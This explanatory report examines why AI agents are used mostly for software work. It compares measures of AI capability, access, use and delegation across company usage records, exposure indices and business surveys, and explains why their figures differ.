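# Why AI agents are used mainly for coding: the gap between what AI can do and what businesses use it for

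## What is compared: ability, access and use

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to act over several steps, for instance by running code, searching files or sending messages. Agents developed out of chatbots such as ChatGPT, which could do little more than reply in text when OpenAI launched it in 2022. Software companies now offer agents for customer service, sales, finance, legal work and other work, but by far the heaviest use is in software development. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of traffic to its Claude models, found that software development makes up nearly half of agent activity.

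Many people in the AI industry take the concentration of AI agents in coding as a sign that businesses leave most of what AI can do unused. They may be right, but their conclusion depends on comparing ability with use, and people measure both in several ways that are not directly comparable.

### A chatbot, a reasoning model and an agent

Suppose a clerk in a manufacturer's accounts department has to sort out a routine billing problem. A supplier has billed the company $2,100 for 500 brackets at $4.20 each, but the purchase order gives a price of $3.80 and the warehouse logged only 460 brackets.

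With a plain chatbot, the clerk pastes in the invoice, explains what is wrong and asks for a letter to the supplier. The chatbot writes a decent letter within seconds, but the clerk has already done the hard part, which was finding the order and the warehouse record and noticing that both disagree with the invoice.

A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such systems as generating and comparing several answers in a "chain of thought", and notes that they do better on hard mathematics and science questions when they get more computing time. The clerk can upload the order, the delivery note and the supply contract and ask what the firm owes. The model might compare the quantities, find a clause that allows a surcharge on rush orders, work out that this was not a rush order, and answer $1,748, for 460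 brackets at $3.80 each. The clerk still has to collect the documents and act on the answer.

An agent told to settle an invoice queries the purchasing database, opens the warehouse log, searches the mailbox for any later agreement on price, puts a hold on the payment and drafts a message to the supplier, perhaps stopping for the clerk's approval before sending it. Each of these actions is a tool call. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses "tools" to mean the software that lets an agent carry out such actions. The model may well be the same reasoning model as before, and the difference is the access and permissions that somebody has set up around it. Mistakes can also do more harm, because a wrong letter on the clerk's screen harms nobody but a wrong message sent to a supplier can start a quarrel.

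People in the field disagree about what counts as an agent, and the programmer Simon Willison collects rival definitions on his blog. Anthropic counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a narrower definition, which also requires the system to make plans, adapt over several uncertain steps and work with "little to no human oversight". Anthropic found signs of a human in the loop behind 73% of the tool calls it examined, so a good part of what it counts as agent activity might not meet the Singapore definition. The broader definition works better for studying business use, since an invoice agent that waits for approval still does something a chatbot cannot.

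A coding agent is an agent that works by writing and running code. Willison gives Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI as popular examples. People who are not programmers use them too.

### From access to profit

A model's ability to settle an invoice can affect the manufacturer's profit only after several stages, and a firm can stall at any of them.

| Stage | In the accounts department | Where it would show up |
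|---|---|---|
| Access | The firm pays for a license for every clerk | Contracts, license counts |
| Any use | A clerk has tried the system at least once | Surveys that ask "have you ever" |
| Frequent use | A clerk turns to it every week or every day | Surveys on frequency, login records |
| Delegation to an agent | A clerk hands over a whole dispute and checks the result | Records of tool calls |
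| Redesigned process | The agent matches every invoice on arrival; clerks see only the mismatches | Interviews, case studies |
| Measured effect on profit | Settling disputes costs less, and the accounts show it | Accounts, controlled experiments |

Suppose the department has forty clerks. All have a license, thirty have tried the system, twelve use it every week and three hand disputes to an agent. The firm could accurately report an "adoption rate" of 100%, 75%, 30% or 7.5%. If it says it "uses agents", it could mean a pilot, which is a limited trial, or production use, where its real work depends on the system.

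Access does not guarantee use. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) reports that 14% of people active every month on the company's paid business product had never used reasoning. People who do use AI may also delegate only part of the work. In the coding sessions studied in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only about 20% of those about how to do it.

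OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, sees the shortfall in the redesign of processes. "We have not really seen enterprise AI penetrate enterprise business process," he told a summit in India, as Marketing Edge reported. Profit is even further off. In *Most Companies Are Waiting for an AI Payoff They Haven't Built*, the commentator Markus Brinsa (2026) compares a survey in which 78% of firms used AI with another in which 56% of chief executives saw neither higher revenue nor lower costs from it. The surveys had different respondents, so one figure cannot be subtracted from the other, but they measure different stages, use and financial return.

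Firms do not always pass through the stages in order. A company's software can send requests directly to a model through an interface called an API, so an agent may be sorting a firm's invoices even if its clerks have never used a chatbot. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, distinguish AI use, AI integration and "agentic transformation", and note that a firm may use AI tools without delegating economically significant work to them. They also decline to pool adoption figures from Eurostat, the OECD and McKinsey, because the figures cover different populations and use different definitions.

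### The adoption gap and the "capability overhang"

The adoption gap is the difference between the work AI can do and the work people use it for. AI companies often call it "capability overhang", an older phrase with a less settled meaning.

An older, related idea is the hardware overhang, which AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines as a situation where enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist by the time somebody develops the software. In March 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, applied the idea to abilities. In a passage that Willison reproduces, Clark wrote that GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released, had a capability overhang because not even OpenAI knew everything it could do. In this sense, the overhang consists of abilities that nobody has found yet.

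In January 2026 the phrase "capability overhang" kept coming up at the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to a post by OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, that Fortune (2026) covered. OpenAI published several texts on the subject that month. In these texts, AI's abilities are known and users lag behind them, but the definition of the overhang varies. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) compares what AI can do with the value that people, businesses and countries get from it, while *Ending the Capability Overhang* compares it with how typical users use the tools. George Osborne (2026), the former British chancellor who runs the company's program for governments, described the overhang as a gap "between those who are taking advantage of these tools and everybody else", which compares users with each other and leaves out what AI can do.

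OpenAI's main measurement fits Osborne's version best. Among subscribers to the same plan, those at the 95th percentile used seven times as much of the models' reasoning as the median subscriber. OpenAI concedes that this is an imperfect proxy because it does not capture the most the tools can do. The measurement also does not distinguish people who neglect the tool from people whose problems are easy.

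Anthropic calls its version of this gap the "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. In early 2026 it cited an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, only one in a thousand stretches of uninterrupted work lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns against comparing the two figures directly, because METR's figure, known as a time horizon, is the time a skilled human would need, while the 42 minutes is how long the model ran. A fast model could do a five-hour human task in 42 minutes, so the difference between the figures doesn't prove there is a gap.

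People who speak of an overhang often run together three claims that call for different evidence.

One explanation for the gap is that the models can do the work but people do not use them for it. Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, argues along these lines in Semafor's *AI's challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026). He says employees give AI tasks that are too small, such as using a chatbot as a search engine, or far too big. If he is right, training and reorganization would close much of the gap even if the models stopped improving.

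Critics reply that models do well in tests and then fail in real work. On this view, the manufacturer that keeps agents away from its invoices is behaving sensibly, and the gap lies partly in the tests. *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, a heise online article on OpenAI's report, argues that AI may not yet be ready for deployment everywhere and that the company's warning is also advertising. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), went further and called the talk of a gap "a way to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit", meaning that not enough people want the product as it is. Evans was referring mainly to the many consumers who do not pay, so his remark applies less to firms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which was written by people who were not selling agents, nonetheless listed reliability as a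 remaining bottleneck for agents.

Counting tool calls may also understate how much agents are used outside coding. Suppose a coding agent needs sixty tool calls to repair one bug and the invoice agent needs six to settle one dispute. A firm that repairs one bug and settles ten disputes will show an even split between software and finance, although ten of the eleven jobs were in finance. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample has this bias, because software work involves long runs of repeated file edits. It also sees only its own traffic. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) counted deployed systems instead and found that 48% of 69 agents were in technology and 44% in finance and banking, in categories that overlap. The sample is small, but its distribution is much more even.

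All three claims could be true at once, in different departments of the same company. Low usage figures don't prove that firms are wasting capable tools, because usage would also look low if the tools did not work or if the work went through a channel that nobody counted.

### Theoretical and observed exposure

Economists have tried to measure both sides of the gap, task by task. They start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what people in each occupation do. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) describes the most influential attempt. In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge whether AI could at least halve the time each task takes without loss of quality. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could do this, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's theoretical exposure is the average score of its tasks,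 weighted by their importance or by the time they take.

For example, an accounts clerk might spend 40% of the time writing to suppliers, which scores 1, 40% matching invoices against the firm's database, which scores 0.5, and 20% visiting the warehouse, which scores 0. The clerk's exposure is then 0.4 + 0.2 + 0, or 60%. The half credit is a convention. If tasks that need software nobody has built yet earned no credit, the figure would be 40%, and with full credit it would be 80%. Most of the difference between the 2023 index and the one Mouchel and colleagues built comes from these tasks. They argue that no data can settle how much credit such tasks deserve.

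Observed exposure is the counterpart to theoretical exposure and is calculated from usage records. Anthropic introduced it in a March 2026 study of the labor market. A task counts only if it appears often enough in work-related Claude traffic and was feasible according to the 2023 ratings. Use gets full weight when Claude does the task by itself and half weight when it assists a person. Even in computer and mathematical occupations, where AI use is heaviest, observed exposure was only 33%, compared with theoretical exposure of 94%.

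Part of that gap comes from how the observed score is calculated. If programmers used Claude's help on every task but never handed one over entirely, the score would reach only 50%. Some of the gap may also reflect real obstacles. The 2023 ratings list authorizing drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic had never seen Claude do it. Anthropic says that use in general may fall short because of model limits, legal constraints, and the need for special software and human checks. Low use of Claude also does not prove that no AI does the work. Mouchel and colleagues give the example of legal professionals, who may rely on specialized services that Anthropic cannot see.

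Yin and Ogut (2026) note in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of US jobs but 32% of consumer conversations with Claude. An exposure score based on such data therefore reflects who uses the platform as well as the technology itself. Yin and Ogut recommend distinguishing what AI could do in a task, how many workers have adopted AI, and what those workers do with it.

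The June edition of the Anthropic Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) has since added a measure called reported exposure, which is the share of their own tasks that workers say AI could do entirely by itself. Managers made up 23% of the respondents, who were Claude users, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that managers use Claude for things other than managing.

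### Two meanings of "coding"

That mismatch between people and tasks matters most for coding, because the word can mean a department or a way of working. In one example from Anthropic's study of coding sessions, a lawyer has a coding agent write a script that flags missing clauses across a folder of contracts. In another, an accountant who has never used the programming language Python tells the agent exactly which reconciliation rules a Python script must enforce. The study assigns the lawyer's session to the legal occupations even if most of the work in it is software. It also sorts sessions into nine kinds of work, and in two of them, data analysis and writing documents, code is incidental or absent.

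Given two thousand invoices, the invoice agent might write a short program to compare them with the purchase orders. This work counts as finance if it is classified by department, and as software if it is classified by type of action. Any figure for the share of coding therefore depends on which classification it uses.

### The kinds of evidence

AI companies' usage records show most directly what agents do, action by action, but each company sees only its own customers. Surveys of firms and data on what firms pay for cover the whole economy, but they mostly measure whether firms have access to AI and whether they use it at all. Surveys of workers and other individuals also measure how often people use it, and AI companies' records show which features people have tried. Tests of office work measure ability under conditions their designers choose. Experiments inside firms compare people who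 have the tool with people who do not, so they can isolate its effect on time or output, usually for one task in one company. Companies' own accounts of their agents are the main source on delegation and redesigned processes, and the companies decide what to include.

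## What agents are used for, in the records of AI companies

### A million tool calls

Software development made up nearly half of agent activity in a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that Anthropic drew from its public API in late 2025 and early 2026. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent. The calls came from agents that thousands of customers had built for themselves. Anthropic used Claude to assign each call to a field of work, based on the call and the instructions and messages around it.

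The technology site The Decoder covered the study under the headline *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The headline overstates the data, because the other half of the calls belonged to many smaller fields or to none that Claude could identify.

Claude also judged how closely people supervised the agents. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% showed signs of a human in the loop. The 73% is an upper bound, because when Anthropic checked some of these labels by hand, it found that Claude sometimes saw a person where there was none but was nearly always right when it saw no one. However, a customer's staff may review an agent's work after it leaves the API, where Anthropic can't see it.

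Only 0.8% of the calls seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This share can be low even if many jobs include an irreversible action, because the harmless steps count as calls too. If an agent makes a hundred database lookups and then sends one email in each job, about 1% of its calls are irreversible, although every job ends in an action that can't be undone.

The sample also mixes real work with tests. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades some agents ordered took place, and it believes that many of the riskiest calls came from security evaluations. The shares for software and the other fields may therefore include a good deal of work that no business depends on.

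### Counting calls and counting sessions

Such a sample can be heavily biased toward work that needs many tool calls. If a company's agents run 20 coding sessions of 80 calls each and 80 office sessions of 20 calls each, both kinds of work produce 1,600 calls, so coding makes up 50% of the calls but only 20% of the sessions. A chart of calls and a chart of sessions would both be accurate, but they would give different impressions of what the company mainly uses agents for.

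More generally, if coding accounts for half of all calls, its share of sessions is 1/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the number of calls in a typical coding session divided by the number in a typical office session. Coding has a third of the sessions if *r* is 2, and 9% if *r* is 10. Anthropic can't calculate *r* because it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions. It does have session data for its own coding agent, Claude Code, where people typically send about four prompts and each prompt sets off about ten actions, or roughly 40 actions per session. Nobody has published a matching figure for agents that handle invoices or sales leads.

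The correction could therefore shrink coding's share a great deal, but it would raise any single department's share much less. In the example, a business function with 3% of the calls has 96 calls, which amount to about five sessions out of a hundred. Even if coding fell to 20%, sales and finance would still have small shares, because the rest of the work is spread over so many fields.

Counting sessions can also mislead, because a session in which an agent rewrites a payment system counts as much as one in which it drafts a thank-you note. Neither calls nor sessions measure the value of the work, but calls are probably the better guide to how much computing agents use, and sessions to how many separate jobs people give them.

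Apart from seeing only its own traffic, Anthropic relied on a model's labels and, for privacy reasons, could not read the underlying messages.

### How much freedom agents get

Anthropic bases its claim of a "deployment overhang" on data from Claude Code rather than the API, because it can follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish. It measured how long Claude works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median stretch lasts about 45 seconds. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of stretches rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell to about 42 as the number of users doubled.

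The time that agents ran rose smoothly, whereas it should have jumped with each new release if the models' ability alone determined it. Anthropic infers that users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious jobs, while the product itself improved. Consistent with this, new users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users who have had 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to watch it work and step in instead of approving each step in advance.

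This is decent evidence that people restrict agents at first and relax later. It is much weaker evidence of how much they restrict them, because most jobs may be short, and a 45-second stretch looks the same whether the user was cautious or the request was small. Claude Code also asks for approval of every action unless the user changes the setting, so part of the trend may come from people finding the setting.

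The 42 minutes can't be compared with METR's estimate of nearly five hours, partly because the first is machine time and the second is human time. METR also tests models in an idealized setting, with nobody to consult and nothing at stake. In Claude Code, the agent often stops by itself. In 35% of those cases it was offering the user a choice between approaches, and in 12% it lacked a password or other access. METR's long test tasks contain no such pauses. The pauses occur mostly in programming sessions, so the comparison mainly concerns the field where agents already have the most freedom.

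### The Economic Index: programmers leave the chat window

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on what people do with Claude, covers a longer period and includes ordinary chat. It matches conversations and API requests to the work tasks in O\*NET. In September 2025, coding was the largest use worldwide, while education and science were gaining ground, as eWeek reported in *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* (2025). In data from that November, Anthropic found more than 3,000 tasks on Claude.ai, its chat site. The ten most common made up 24% of conversations, and most of those ten involved coding.

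By February 2026 the top ten tasks' share of chats had fallen to 19%, but there was little sign that offices had begun to use chat for new kinds of work. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the March edition of the Index, traced much of the fall to two other changes. First, programmers were moving from the chat site to Claude Code, whose traffic the Index counts under the API. Since August 2025, the share of computer and mathematical tasks had risen by 14% on the API and fallen by 18% on Claude.ai, where it still stood at 35%. Second, more casual users arrived. Personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total in three months, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because of school holidays.

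On the API, by contrast, usage became more concentrated, with the top ten tasks growing from 28% of traffic in August 2025 to 33% in February. Claude Code breaks a programming job into many small requests, and the Index labels each one separately. The Index therefore has some of the same bias as the tool-call sample.

Firms also automate through the API. Anthropic calls a use "automation" when Claude carries out a task with little input from a person, and "augmentation" when the person iterates, learns or checks work with it. Augmentation made up just over half of Claude.ai conversations in November, while automation dominated the API. In February, automation fell sharply in the API too, probably in part because Claude Code users, unlike an automated billing system, send corrections and follow-up requests.

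Between November and February, the share of API use for sales and outreach at least doubled, as did the share for automated trading and market monitoring. The sales work included researching potential customers and drafting cold emails. Customer service, including automated answers to questions about payments and bills, was already common. The published report doesn't give the starting shares for sales and trading, so both may still be small, since a function that doubled from half a percent would reach only one percent.

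The June edition classified conversations by what they produced. It covered chat and Cowork, an agent that Anthropic launched in January 2026 for people who don't work in a programmer's terminal. Of these conversations, 17% produced explanations, 15% documents and reports, and 11% guidance, while about a sixth produced code and technical work. Among conversations for work, documents and reports led with 20%, ahead of explanations, email drafts and analyses. The count excluded Claude Code, so it leaves out most of the programming.

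The same edition compared how people handle the same kind of output in different products. A blog post typically takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. On a five-point scale of how much Claude decides for itself, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher overall, and about two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same work. Among sessions that ran on the same class of model, Sonnet, the gap was 0.26 points. People who use a coding agent to write a blog post are probably unusual, and some may have set up the steps beforehand. Still, the choice of product seems to affect how much people delegate, regardless of what the model can do.

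### Office work in an agent made for it

The February study covered customers' own agents on the API and Claude Code, so it left out Cowork, the Anthropic product most likely to show office work. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) partly fills this gap, covering 1.2 million sessions from more than 600,000 organizations over three weeks in May 2026. Software development made up 8.7% of the sessions. DevOps and infrastructure, which means running and maintaining software systems, made up another 7%, bringing the total to just under 16%.

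The largest category was "business process and operations", with 33.4% of sessions. It includes merging scattered updates into one report, building checklists for new employees and reconciling spreadsheets. Content creation and copywriting came second, with 16.4%. Anthropic calls much of this "the work around the work", meaning tasks that are part of many jobs but seldom the main duty in any of them. For example, a lawyer may have Cowork format and file documents but make the legal judgments herself. Legal and compliance work as such made up 1.3% of sessions, and customer support 0.8%.

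These figures are evidence against the idea that people use agents only for code, but they are hard to compare with the February ones. Anthropic's categories for Cowork didn't include finance, marketing or human resources, so most of that work was counted as business operations, which is part of the reason that category is so large. The API study had separate labels for finance and sales, which made each look small. A manufacturer's invoice agent could therefore count toward a category with a third of the sessions in the Cowork study and one with a few percent of the calls in the API study.

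Anthropic also capped the number of Cowork sessions it collected per hour, so the data show shares but not volumes. Cowork's office sessions would barely change the overall picture if it handled a hundredth as much work as Claude Code, but would change it a lot if it handled the same amount. The published figures don't show which case is closer to the truth.

### People who use a coding agent without being programmers

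People also use Claude Code for office work. Anthropic sorted about 400,000 interactive sessions, run by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, by their main purpose. Writing, fixing and testing code, together with directing other agents, made up 56%. Another 17% went to running software, such as deploying or monitoring it, and 14% to planning or to understanding an existing system. Data analysis and documents made up 13% overall, but their share rose from about 10% to about 20% during the period. The share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%.

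Anthropic then had Claude infer each person's occupation from clues such as file names, legal filings or financial reports, and told it not to treat coding as a sign that someone was a programmer. Claude could infer an occupation in about 70% of sessions. Computing occupations were the largest group, followed by business and finance, then arts and media, management, and the sciences. Outside software, management, sales and legal occupations grew fastest.

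In sessions that produced code, people in other occupations succeeded nearly as often as software workers. Anthropic counted a session as a "verified success" only if a model judged it successful and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests, code saved to a project or the user's explicit confirmation. Software workers reached verified success in 34% of these sessions and everyone else in 29%. On a looser measure that includes partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%. Managers had a slightly higher rate of verified success than software workers, perhaps because they know how to direct others or because they are more likely to tell Claude that the result is what they wanted.

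Users' knowledge of the subject mattered more for success than their job title. Sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time when the user seemed a novice at the task, and 28% to 33% of the time when the user was rated intermediate or higher. The difference remained when Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject. An accountant who knows how the books must balance can apparently get a working script without knowing how to write one.

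This suggests that not knowing how to program is no longer a serious obstacle for people who try a coding agent. It is weak evidence about people who don't try one, because the lawyers in the sample had chosen to install a programmer's tool and may be more technical than most of their colleagues. The strict measure also favors code, because a market report has no test suite to pass, and a good one can fail to count as a verified success unless the user says it was good. Anthropic doesn't know what happened afterward, such as whether anyone ran the accountant's script at the end of the next month.

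### Records from other companies

OpenAI has published the closest counterpart, using data from its agent Codex. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that the most common categories of request were software work among individual customers, business customers and OpenAI's own staff. Their classifier sorted requests by what the user wanted to achieve, not by the tools Codex used. If a clerk asked for a reconciled ledger and Codex wrote a script to produce it, the request should not have counted as coding. Office work misclassified as coding is therefore unlikely to explain much of the software share in these data.

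The study also broke down use by job title at firms where OpenAI had good data on titles. It measured use in output tokens, the small units of text that a model generates. The average engineer at these firms generated 26.8% of their tokens in Codex and the rest in ChatGPT, while the average person in a legal role generated 1.9% in Codex. When everyone's tokens in each group are added together, Codex's share is 88.3% for engineers and 17.6% for legal staff. The legal figures differ so much because few legal staff use Codex, but those who do generate far more text with it than their colleagues generate in chat. The average per person therefore understates how much legal departments use agents.

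Outside software, use of Codex is growing fast from a small base. OpenAI says that since August 2025 the number of users who are not developers has risen 137-fold among individual accounts and 189-fold among organizations, but it does not give the starting numbers. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports more than five million weekly users in early June. About 20% of them, or roughly a million people, are knowledge workers who use Codex mainly for things other than software. OpenAI published the figure to promote the product, but it also says that developers are still the largest group.

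*AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 5.5 million sessions of Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which is built into Microsoft's office software. In one week of February 2026, requests for information and for improvements to existing text made up almost 60% of prompts. Programming help, writing new content and analysis together made up about 20%. The study covers chat, not agents, as does most of the data behind *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), which found that writing, communication and synthesizing information are the most common uses of ChatGPT's version for large firms.

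Office workers evidently do use AI for their work, and coding is only a modest part of what they ask chatbots to do. Coding makes up a much larger share of what agents are used for, except with agents designed for office work, such as Cowork.

OpenRouter is a service through which developers reach the models of many companies. Its *State of AI* (2025) reports that programming grew from 11% of all tokens in May 2025 to around 50% in November. The match with Anthropic's nearly 50% is partly a coincidence, since OpenRouter counted tokens and Anthropic counted tool calls. OpenRouter's figure does make it unlikely that the concentration in coding is peculiar to Claude, which many programmers prefer. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers too, and coding agents use many tokens because they reread long files as they work.

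Perplexity's agent, which works inside the company's web browser, Comet, has a different set of users. According to eMarketer's summary of *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), a study of those users, 57% of requests to the agent were for productivity, learning and research, 16% for media and entertainment, and 10% for shopping. Course materials were among the most common subjects, so the figures cover use by students and consumers as much as by firms.

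The share of software work thus depends heavily on the product and on what its maker counts:

| Product | What the company counted | Period | Share for software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, public API | Tool calls | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Nearly 50% |
| Claude Code | Sessions | October 2025 to April 2026 | 56%, or 73% with running software |
| Claude.ai | Conversations | February 2026 | 35% |
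| Claude Cowork | Sessions | May 2026 | 8.7%, or 15.7% with infrastructure |
| OpenRouter | Tokens | November 2025 | Around 50% |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | Prompts | February 2026 | Below 20% |

Nobody has combined these products into one total, and the companies don't publish the volumes needed to do so. Estimating what agents do across the whole economy therefore means guessing how much weight to give each row.

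Some evidence comes from outside the AI companies. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) studies 177,000 tools published for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. Technical work dominates there too. Finance has more tools that take actions, rather than only read information, than its high stakes would suggest. In medicine, the tools help with tasks such as processing images but do not authorize prescriptions. Published tools are only indirect evidence of how agents are used, though. Programmers write most of them and naturally start with their own problems, and a firm that connects an agent to its private accounting system has no reason to publish the connection.

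Independent researchers seldom see the companies' records. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) described a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies, while Anthropic still collected the data. The company acknowledged that a handful of labs hold most of the data on real use. The records also go out of date quickly. In mid-November 2026, the Economic Index's public dashboard still listed June 26 as its last update, and the tool-call sample was about nine months old. Several generations of models have come out since, so the split between coding and other work may well have changed.

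### Exposure, occupation by occupation

A few very active programmers can dominate usage shares. Observed exposure partly avoids this problem because it counts tasks rather than traffic, but it still puts computing occupations at only 33%, far below their theoretical exposure.

Customer service representatives, like programmers, have relatively high observed exposure, according to Anthropic, because firms automate a large part of their tasks through the API. By February 2026, 49% of occupations had at least a quarter of their tasks appear in Claude's records. That figure had barely changed since November, although the number of users had grown. New users were mostly doing things that earlier users had already done.

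Claude users surveyed by Anthropic tended to report more exposure than the records show for their occupation, but less than the theoretical figure. They used AI more than most people, so their answers are not a neutral estimate.

The 2023 ratings behind the theoretical figures were made before agents were common. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) uses a measure designed for agents. Two AI models rated 18,796 task descriptions on a scale from 0 (an agent can't take over the work) to 3 (an agent can finish it alone). Half of the tasks were rated 2 or higher, meaning an agent could do substantial parts of them, but only 2.4% were rated 3.

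On this measure, a person still has a step to do in almost every task, so few tasks could be fully automated even if firms adopted agents everywhere. The measure also changes which occupations seem to lag. Clerical jobs have the highest shares of fully delegable tasks. They include typists, receptionists, data entry clerks, contact center salespeople and "coding clerks", who assign codes to records and don't write software. Yet usage records are full of software work. If the ratings are right, agents have spread furthest in a field where people still have to finish most tasks, and less far in some where agents could work alone. However, the ratings are only models' opinions of written task descriptions, and the two models could have shared the same mistakes even though they agreed fairly well.

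*Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) uses a measure that falls between ratings and usage data. It compares the tasks in each occupation with the agents that people have built and shared on GitHub, a site where programmers store and publish code. The resulting index can rank occupations by how much of their work people have already tried to delegate to agents. It doesn't give a percentage that can be compared with observed or theoretical exposure, and it misses agents that firms keep private.

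The most recent detailed record is Anthropic's analysis, published in November 2026, of 207,049 sessions in which people used Claude for research. Data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of those in Claude Code, EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*, although Anthropic estimated that researchers spend only 27.6% of their time on it. Scientists in an accompanying survey rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than data analysis. Even within this one profession, people use the coding agent most for data analysis, which already consists largely of running code.

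## What firms say they use and what they pay for

AI companies' records cover only their own customers, so estimates of how many firms use AI at all come from surveys of firms. Their estimates range from about a quarter of firms to nearly nine in ten. Most surveys cover AI of any kind, including a chatbot that one employee uses to draft emails, and only a few cover agents specifically.

### A quarter of firms: official statistics

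The US Census Bureau has asked about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey since September 2023. The Bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million businesses from nearly all US employers outside farming. It splits the sample into six panels and sends the questionnaire to one panel every two weeks, so each firm receives it every twelve weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an extra set of AI questions that the Bureau asked in the winter of 2025–26. About 117,000 businesses responded, or around 10% of those asked. If firms that use AI are more or less willing to respond than others, the published rates are too high or too low by an amount that is hard to check.

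In the first survey, 3.7% of firms said they had used AI in the previous two weeks. By early October 2026 the figure was 24.6%, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Bureau's data by Kent Applied, a consultancy that sells AI services to healthcare providers. The two figures aren't comparable because the Bureau changed the question. It first asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services", so a manufacturer that used an AI agent only for invoices could truthfully answer no. Since November 2025 it has asked about AI in any business function, which raised the rate from about 10% to about 18%, according to *AI and Employment* by the economist Tabarrok (2026).

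*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the two wordings by industry. With the new wording, the reported rate of AI use in professional services, which include law, accounting and computer services, rose by 47%, from about 23% to about 33% of firms. In manufacturing it rose by 159%, from about 5% to about 12%. Many manufacturers had probably already been using AI in their offices, which the old question missed.

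Large firms use AI more than small ones, but use does not rise steadily with size. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the six most recent surveys and got 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees, 21.1% for firms with five to nine, and 23.3% for firms with one to four. Willison also reports that the Bureau changed the question again on October 19, 2026, following an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this used to be called AI. Nobody knows yet whether the new name changes the answers.

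Differences between sectors are smaller than the AI companies' records might suggest. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 39.7% of firms in the information sector, which includes software publishers, used AI in May 2026, compared with 33.9% in finance and insurance, about 14% in retail and 19.8% overall. In April, firms had expected the overall rate to reach about 22% by the fall.

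In the European Union, 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to Eurostat data on the EU's official European Data Portal. National rates ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, The Brussels Times reported in *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The most common use across the EU was analyzing written language, which 11.8% of firms did. Ireland's Central Statistics Office found that 57.7% of large Irish firms and 17.2% of small ones used AI. Only 6.2% of Irish firms used it to automate workflows or help with decisions, the category closest to what agents do.

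### Nearly nine in ten: surveys of managers

McKinsey, a consulting firm that sells advice on AI, reports much higher figures. *The State of AI in 2025* (McKinsey, 2025) found that 88% of organizations used AI in at least one business function, up from 78% a year earlier. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure at 89%, based on an online questionnaire that 1,719 people in 97 countries answered in May and June 2026. The answers were weighted by each country's share of world output. Thirty-six percent of the respondents worked for organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

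In its survey, McKinsey counts an organization as an AI user if it regularly uses AI in at least one function. A bank with ten thousand employees qualifies if its marketing team regularly uses an image generator. Among respondents at organizations that use AI, 44% said they were scaling it across the enterprise, up from 38% a year earlier. The rest were still experimenting or running pilots.

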